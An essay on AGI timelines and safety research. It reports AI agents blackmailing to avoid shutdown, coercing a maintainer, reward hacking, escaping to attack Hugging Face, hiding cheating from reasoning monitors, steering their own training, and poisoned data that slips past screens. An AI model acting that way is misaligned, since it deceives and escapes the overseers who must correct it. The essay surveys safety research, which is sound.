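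His main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, so little work would remain once developers found it. He adds that LLMs get human-level skills early by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to work its way up, as AlphaZero did. People can also work their way up without a model to copy. Children who grew up without a grammatical language have invented one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language. On this view, anything that would stop a brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do such work, developers could make it larger and faster and run many copies that share what they learn. Developers who got stuck on a detail could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

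One reader's reply challenges nearly every step of the argument. The reader notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet LLMs took years of research. The first versions of a new method would probably be inefficient, the reader argues, and developers would combine them with LLMs or train them on human text to get results sooner. The reader therefore expects someone with a large cluster of chips to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

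Go offers a rough measure of how fast a system might pass through the human range. The reader estimates that ten times the computation moved AlphaGo Zero up by two to four standard deviations among human players. At that rate, going from a skilled player to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times the computation. A company that already owns large data centres could manage that increase, but it would take some time.

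Byrnes replies to such arguments that slow progress needs a bottleneck, and he can't see what it would be. The reader suggests that the bottleneck could be efficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of thinking to match the best experts, and closing that gap would take time.

The reader's account fits the history of AI better, since early versions of successful methods have usually been expensive and only partly useful. Byrnes could still be right about a method that doesn't start from imitation, because LLMs already do so much that a weak rival would get little attention. If so, other methods would look unimpressive until shortly before AGI, and their lack of impressive results would not show that AGI was far away.

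### Whether current models could find the next method

The wait would be shorter if AI systems did much of the searching. If they doubled the speed of the whole search, three calendar years would cover six years of research at the current rate. Under the age rule, the chance of another transformer-sized advance within three years would then be 6/15, or 40%, up from 25%. A tenfold speed-up would raise it to 77%. But agents that only write code faster won't double the speed of research if most of the time goes into deciding what to try and waiting for experiments.

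Google DeepMind looked for such a speed-up and found nothing significant, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computation and investment in the organisation.

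The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term covers any use of AI to help build its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this now includes designing architectures, adjusting settings, generating training data and fixing bugs. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in just over five weeks, but Kavukcuoglu didn't say that the process could run without people.

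AI could easily help a company release models faster without making their abilities grow faster. But Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with making the models better, which is harder to reconcile with the October report's findings. Either the situation changed quickly or the two assessments used different standards. The October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements.

OpenAI is more confident about its own progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist,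 Jakub Pachocki, takes the acceleration seriously enough to have called for companies to slow down voluntarily. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described coding agents that speed up research but perform unevenly.

A faster intern is useful in any line of research, but most of this evidence concerns improvements to LLMs. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) treats paradigm shifts and recursive self-improvement as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence, and they could be separate before AGI too. A laboratory might double the speed of LLM development without getting any closer to a replacement for LLMs.

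Byrnes expects LLMs to remain research aids, like Google search or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture makes that look too pessimistic, because a model found an idea that specialists had missed for years. But a new learning algorithm may be harder to recognise than a proof. Small experiments are the way to compare thousands of candidates with the least compute, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest at small scale and became enormous only in large runs. An automated search that kept only the winners of small experiments could therefore discard an algorithm that would be far better at large scale.

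In Epoch AI's tests, models given research tasks also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. For now, AI seems more likely to shorten the search for a new method by helping people test their ideas than by choosing the right idea itself. That could change quickly if OpenAI meets its 2028 target.

### What experts expect

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for AI researchers, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that the question was about "scaling up current AI approaches". The answers don't show when respondents expected AGI to arrive. A researcher who expected one new idea in 2027 and AGI in 2029 could have given the same answer as one who expected no AGI this century.

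The sample also leaned towards universities. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of the 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 20% of respondents were students. People could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% figure may come from far fewer than 475 people.

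Among survey respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, about 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. LLMs have since proved famous conjectures, with symbolic programs used mainly to check the results. The respondents' doubts about scaling may also be out of date.

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

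More than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This suggests that many researchers think current work could have serious consequences fairly soon, though it is not a forecast either.

Some prominent researchers don't think a missing idea implies a long delay. Hassabis gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, yet he expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala. He must think researchers would find any missing ideas quickly. Sutskever's talk of a new "age of research" is also compatible with a short wait. In his account in *Transformer*, the last such age ran from 2012 to 2020. Those eight years produced the transformer and ended with GPT-3, and he says researchers now have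 much bigger computers.

In November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By minimal AGI he means AI that can do the everyday mental work most people can do, so his forecast could come true even if AI still fell short of the best human experts.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a higher standard, superintelligence. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. The new forecast assumes that AI research will turn out to be enough like mathematics,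 where a computer can check each answer.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects slower progress. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That is later than Legg's forecast partly because full automation requires much more than minimal AGI. Erdil and Patel disagree more directly, because both were talking about AI that surpasses or matches the best experts.

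Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. If the same correction applied to longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years.

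But it may not apply, because existing methods kept working during those 18 months, so the people who trusted the trend did best. Their success is only weak evidence that they would be good at predicting a discovery.

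## Safety work if ability comes from human digital culture

Safety researchers can't wait for forecasters to agree on where AGI will come from, so they have to decide now what sort of system to prepare for. If it comes mainly from human digital culture, there is a hopeful argument that part of the job is already done:

1. To predict human writing, a model has to learn what people want and what they consider right and wrong.
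2. It also learns to portray many kinds of people, including honest and considerate ones.
3. Post-training therefore doesn't have to build good values from nothing. It only has to select a decent character from those the model can already portray.

Adam Marblestone makes a version of this argument in Transformer. He thinks a model trained on a vast sample of human thought starts out close to "something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". He also thinks an AI based on neuroscience might be "pretty dangerous", and that we may have "dodged a bullet" because companies commercialised models trained on human data instead.

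But a model can represent a norm without following it. A model that can finish a detective novel can portray both the murderer and the detective. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can select the right character and keep the model in that character.

### How a predictor becomes an assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes in detail how this selection might work. Its starting point, as in the detective story, is that a model that predicts text well has to keep track of what the people in the text know and want.

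To turn such a model into a chatbot, developers give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have it write the Assistant's lines. Post-training then makes helpful and accurate lines more likely. According to Marks and colleagues, the model can still portray many characters after post-training, which mainly determines which one the Assistant is.

A strict version of this account treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule:

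new odds = old odds × (chance that character A would write this reply ÷ chance that character B would)

Suppose the odds are 2 to 98 that the Assistant is a saboteur rather than a careful programmer. A saboteur would write a program with a security hole half the time, and a careful programmer 1% of the time. Training on one such program multiplies the odds by 50, which makes the saboteur slightly more likely than not. A second program raises the probability to 98%. Real training shifts the odds in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is somewhat too strong.

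Some evidence for the general account comes from odd behaviour that developers had no reason to train. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock goal from stories about AI takeovers. Researchers have also found a pattern of activity inside models that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

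One experiment suggests that the Assistant character doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. The prompt was an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose Claude's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In many variations on this test, the base model usually treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

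Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the model's behavior the account explains. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulator and every goal belongs to the character. At the other, the model has its own goals and only plays the character, in which case selecting a nicer character wouldn't make the system safe. They also say that much more reinforcement learning might create goals that don't belong to any character.

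### Where blackmail comes from

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the agent wiped. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the plan.

Sornette, Lera and Wu argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that this is unsurprising, because models learn from the whole record of human dealings, which includes threats as well as contracts. They see blackmail as an extreme case of ordinary bargaining that appears when one side has far more power or information than the other. If they are right, a model can learn blackmail from people the same way it learns politeness.

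Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that such behaviour arose mainly because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on patterns learned in pretraining about how an AI acts in a dramatic story. The researchers also considered whether post-training had rewarded the behaviour by accident, or whether it had spread from training on other tasks.

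Several results support this explanation. In a related test on sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs made blackmail and similar acts less common, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This suggests that the model learned some of its bad behaviour from science fiction about AI, rather than only from human bargaining in general. The result can't fully separate the two explanations, because the stories are also examples of good behaviour in general.

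Coercion by AI agents has also happened outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer who maintains the charting library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

These cases weaken the hopeful argument without refuting it. Human writing supplied both the decent character and the blackmailer, and safety training that worked in chats didn't carry over to agents. More recent failures are milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

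### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a more worrying way for a character to change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on programs with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Models trained this way have expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts on or expresses aims its developers don't want.

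*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers train a model on questions about money with answers that are subtly too risky, such as advice to put emergency savings into volatile investments. They then ask the model 56 open-ended questions and collect 1,000 answers to each. Another model scores the answers for alignment, and those that score below 30 count as misaligned.

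The character account explains why training a model on bad financial advice might affect its answers on other subjects. A person who gives harmful advice in one area is more likely to be careless or malicious in others, so the training is evidence for that sort of character. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o and found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that became stronger in the misaligned versions. In pretraining text, the same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they weakened it. They also produced emergent misalignment by training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't require examples of bad answers to copy.

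*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) shows that a model can learn to give bad financial advice without changing its other behaviour, but researchers had to penalise such changes to get this result. General misalignment fitted the training data better and was more stable. It also had more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text, as one would expect if pretraining had already taught the model to portray villains.

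The effect can occur in real work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks. When Anthropic used the model on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Evans adds that some misaligned models write about needing to adopt a "bad boy persona" before they misbehave.

One remedy, inoculation prompting, changes what the bad behaviour implies by adding a request for it to the training prompts. A programmer who writes insecure code because a user asked for it is following instructions, so under Bayes' rule the example is almost no evidence about whether the programmer is a saboteur. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The remedy often works, but the added request can become a trigger for bad behaviour.

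### Adding and removing text about AI

If models learn how an AI should behave from what people write about AI, developers could change the training text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this approach in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by comparing four models with 6.9 billion weights each. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and only the material about AI differed. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed most documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining collection. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AIs behaving badly in difficult situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

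The researchers then described thousands of scenarios and had each model choose between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. They had written the synthetic documents to match some of the scenarios but not the others. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios matched by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
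| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on scenarios the documents didn't cover. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on ordinary ability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

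The evidence that writing about dangerous AI makes models worse is more mixed. Filtering the material out helped, but adding millions of documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate by only six points on the matched scenarios and not at all on the others. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was already fairly close to chance.

Post-training complicated the result further. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model that had read extra documents about bad AI ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make it easier for post-training to target. They did find other ways of adding such documents that caused lasting harm. For now, a developer has a better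 reason to add good examples than to worry about every story with an evil robot. (The test also only measured which of two written options a small model picked, and an agent with real tools might act differently.)

### Training a character

Developers can also shape the character directly after pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, which gave it an opportunity to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

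| Extra training data | Tokens | Average rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI turning down similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that discuss values and ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of the right action helped much less than examples that explained the reasons for it. In the advice data, the AI faces no temptation and takes no action, yet this data worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The quality of the writing also mattered a lot. In the last stage of preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that stage, the rate was 19%.

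Training a model on situations like those in a safety test can make it seem safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it this way, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. In many of the stories, the AI handles a difficult conversation well, and the narrator describes its reasoning and emotions. Training on a large collection of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence for the character account, because none of the material consisted of examples of how to reply to a user.

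A character is useful only if it survives the rest of training. In these experiments the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks were also designed to make the model harmless. In separate work on automated safety training, Anthropic says it didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't protect a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods prevent reward hacking, and they say developers also need to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

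The character may also be incomplete. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The model had learned facts about Claude without fully treating them as facts about itself.

A model with a good character can still be hard to control. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects examples of models that showed signs of scheming for apparently good reasons. Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values. GLM-5.3 avoided cheating partly because it reasoned that dishonest shortcuts "could poison training data". That was a good choice, but a model with worse values could use the same kind of reasoning about how training would change it to resist correction. Decent people also resist when others try to change their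 values, so a model that imitates them well may not be easy to correct.

Character training has the best results of the methods that suit this pathway, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. A model that scores zero for bad behaviour on those tests could still behave badly in situations they don't cover.

### Screening the training data

If a small amount of bad data can change a model's whole character, developers need to keep it out of the training data. They usually screen the training data with another model that looks for harmful content. Two studies from late 2026 found weaknesses in this approach.

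In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues instructed Claude to write training data that would pass a screen but still make a small research model misaligned. The screen resembled those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

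The experiment shows that data can pass a screen and still teach bad behaviour, though the setup deliberately favoured the attacker. An outside attacker probably couldn't practise against the screen so freely, and Anthropic has other defences. Fiction is especially hard to screen because stories are also one of the better ways to improve a model's character. A screen that removed every story with a villain would exclude much of literature and might still miss a subtle story with a bad influence.

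The other weakness is that harmless data can make harmful data more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows this first with a harmless trait. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

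This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists help by providing a contrast. When every list is for Michael, the trait could go with either number lists or the name, and training tends to link it to the lists. The clean lists are number lists without the trait, so only the name still predicts it. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names or replaced all the clean lists with unrelated instructions and answers.

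Misalignment followed a similar pattern, though the effect was much smaller. The bad data consisted of replies that gamed their grading criteria, paired with an inoculation prompt that asked for such replies. A model trained only on this data gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When clean answers to similar tasks made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it stayed at about 4.5%, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed the change.

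The language models had only 4 or 8 billion weights, and the researchers constructed the bad data themselves. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models. But even a very good screen can't detect an effect that comes from a combination of documents if it judges each one separately, and lists of numbers contain nothing suspicious.

Some researchers are looking for harmful data by its effect rather than its content. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the weight changes that a training example would cause with the changes that would make harmful answers more likely. This could catch examples that look innocent, but because it scores examples one at a time, it might still miss those that are harmful only when mixed with others. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where data came from, such as a template that only one source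 uses, so that these features can't become triggers. They haven't tested this, so for now developers will also need to test the trained model with prompts that resemble each source of its data.

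## Safety work if ability comes from reward or a new algorithm

A model trained on human writing can portray many characters, and its developers can try to select a good one. A system that learns only from reward has no such characters to select from. It does more of whatever earned reward, so its behaviour depends on what its designers chose to measure.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean racing well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

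Researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend, as here. Reinforcement learning doesn't guard against it, because the update formula contains the reward but nothing about what the designer wanted. An untrained agent would almost never finish a race by chance, so designers often add small rewards along the way. DeepMind (2020) points out that these added rewards can change which strategy is best, as the targets did in this case. Designers can avoid the problem by rewarding the agent for getting closer to the finish and subtracting the same amount when it retreats, so that going in a circle earns nothing.

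OpenAI also suggested having the agent copy human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. Pretraining later applied this remedy to LLMs on a huge scale, but developers then train them with rewards too. Transformer notes that the boat's behaviour would be much more serious in a system managing a hospital.

### Reward hacking in current models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight situations where they could score well by cheating. In one, a model working in sales can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and the grading program checks only the format. Some models made up a summary for the empty file.

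The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. Cheating rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others, which is consistent with much of the training having been on programming. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because before the training some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

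A higher rate of cheating doesn't show what a model is aiming at. A model that wants to please its grader, the program that scores its answers, behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader:

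1. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They generated a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

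The experiment used snapshots from a training run for OpenAI's o3. One snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a later snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward.

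These snapshots came from a training run for ability alone, with no safety training, so they aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. The size of the trend also varied between tests. But the two copies differed only in their documents, so this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model's aims as well as its abilities.

Reward hacking caused damage in the summer of 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI models spent more than two months exploiting flaws in one of the company's internal software systems, at first to pass messages to each other. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July, then removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models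 and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

Asking models not to cheat has had mixed results. Rogero cites a 2025 experiment by METR, a group that tests AI models, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat". It cheated in 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that naming the specific trick to avoid, or giving the model a way to drop out of an impossible task, cut cheating substantially but did not stop it.

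### What reward does to written reasoning

A developer can have a second model read a reasoning model's written reasoning and look for signs of cheating. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the reasoning model is doing.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether a faulty reward is enough to break the connection. They trained two copies of each of three open models. One copy earned reward for doing what the prompt asked, and the other for doing something else:

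- The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned reward only for exceeding it.
- The prompt asked for a fair comparison of two answers that people liked equally, but the model earned more for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
- The prompt asked for a working program, but the model earned reward only if the program passed some of the tests and failed others.

The copies with faulty rewards cheated 87% of the time on average, against 5% for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. In the word-limit task, a model could write mostly about staying within the limit and then give an answer three times too long.

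The reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in the training punished honest reasoning. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mainly reason about what the prompt asks while training steadily changes the answers. Rogero reports earlier research which found that a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating when developers penalise it for reasoning that a monitor flags. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward avoids that mistake, but Yan and Hewitt's results show that it isn't enough to keep the reasoning informative.

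Their remedy is to tell the model what the reward seems to encourage. A language model compares attempts that earned different rewards and generates possible explanations for the difference. The researchers keep the explanation that most helps an untrained model earn reward and add it to the training prompts. The outputs of models trained this way mention the real target openly, with remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor's score rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

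The method resembles inoculation prompting, since both put the unwanted behaviour into the prompt. It worked without anyone knowing the flaw in advance, which is a big advantage. But Yan and Hewitt's rewards were wrong on every question. A real flaw might affect one task in a thousand, which would make it much harder for a language model to guess.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tried two other remedies. Training on a small set of good examples before reinforcement learning made the reasoning easier to check and gave it more influence on the answer. Adding a reward for those qualities did the same without reducing accuracy, but a model might learn to game that reward, since it is also a measurement.

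Monitoring also has gaps in everyday testing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models often wrote nothing about their cheating while they did it. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway. When AISI asked models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

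These methods all depend on language. A system like AlphaZero doesn't write out reasoning for a monitor to read, and nobody could change its beliefs with fake memos. If AGI comes from a system like that, safety researchers will lose some of their most useful tools.

### Byrnes's argument that AGI will be ruthless

Steven Byrnes expects such a system to be far more dangerous than an LLM. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and won't care whether people live or die, unless somebody invents a way to prevent this. His argument runs as follows:

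1. An AI that can run a company for years or invent a new science must have some way of finding the right actions, because random ones would almost never work.
2. Only two ways are known to work well. One is to imitate skilled people. The other is to want a certain outcome and search for actions that bring it about, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.
3. Imitation can't take an AI very far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence will need consequentialism.
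4. A search for whatever works will include deception and force unless something rules them out, and nobody knows how to rule them out reliably.

Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is supposed to make a person happy. A powerful search would look for the plan most likely to make the person happy, and forcibly drugging them might score very well.

Step 2 is the easiest to question. One reader asked how Byrnes could know that there were only two ways, and he answered that if another plausible route to superintelligence existed, lots of people would be working on it. That is weak support because Byrnes also believes that researchers have missed a simple learning algorithm for decades. The two ways can also mix, since a system could pursue outcomes like a consequentialist while caring about things it learned to care about from people.

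### How thick the layer of goal-seeking is

Byrnes doesn't think current LLMs are ruthless. He believes that nearly all of their ability comes from imitation, and that reward training adds only a little goal-seeking. He cites the finding by Yue and colleagues that base models, given enough attempts, can solve most of what reward-trained models solve.

Measured in bits, pretraining supplies nearly all of what a model needs to solve a problem. If a base model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts and practice makes it succeed every time, practice has supplied about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. A network with random weights would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts, so making it do so reliably takes about 83 bits, and a full solution may contain thousands of tokens.

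Even a small amount of reinforcement learning can matter a great deal for safety. Whether to keep a promise is a one-bit choice, and reinforcement learning changed how snapshots of o3 made it. A model could learn almost everything it knows from people and still have its priorities shaped by the grader that scores it in training.

When readers asked Byrnes what would change his mind, he said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He acknowledged that saying he would be confused is a weaker commitment than saying he would be wrong. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, may come close to running that test. Byrnes was less sure what he would make of an LLM that was kind and whose reinforcement learning had produced results that its base model had almost no chance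 of reaching.

### Well-behaved agents

One reply is that today's AI agents mostly do what people ask and then stop. They are getting better at pursuing goals, so if goal-seeking made a system ruthless, the strongest agents should be the most ruthless. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models didn't consistently cheat more. It concluded that training methods, including alignment training, have a large effect on cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found large differences between developers, with xAI's Grok 4 cheating most and Anthropic's Claude models least.

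Byrnes answers that LLMs are no guide to a system with a different source of ability, just as a frogfish is no guide to a human even though both are animals. That is reasonable for a brain-like AGI. But he also claims that LLMs would become ruthless if developers pushed them to superintelligence by reinforcement learning, and the behaviour of current agents is relevant to that claim. The evidence so far is mixed, since reinforcement learning has increased cheating but other training has kept some very capable models fairly honest.

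A reader who works on continual learning thinks developers could preserve a good character by training it repeatedly as the model learns, and puts the chance of success for LLM-based AGI at over 50%. Byrnes objects that a system that keeps inventing new fields needs a test for which ideas to keep, because otherwise its mistakes would build on each other. Passing that test would then gradually become the system's purpose. If each round of learning overwrote a tenth of what was left of the original character, about a tenth of it would remain after 22 rounds.

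The reader replied that regular character training would stop its influence from shrinking to nothing, and that people also interpret new experiences in light of values they already have. Nobody can settle this yet, because no existing system learns in the open-ended way Byrnes describes. In Anthropic's experiments, the gains from character training lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that later training was also meant to make the model harmless. Rewards for programming can work against character training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes writes code that handles only particular cases, partly because reinforcement learning had rewarded this.

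### What human kindness shows

People learn from reward, make plans and build civilisations, and most of them aren't ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes attributes this to the brain's reward function, the set of inborn signals that make some things feel good and others bad. Evolution built social instincts into it, so people enjoy their friends' approval and care about their friends' welfare. He takes this as a sign, but not proof, that designers could make AGI kind, since human kindness might depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

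A more optimistic reader thinks developers won't need to copy these instincts. People who seemed like good allies did better in the past, and because others were quick to spot a fake, the easiest way to seem caring was to actually care. Developers could apply the same pressure to AI with better tools, because they can see everything a system does, rerun situations with small changes and look inside the network.

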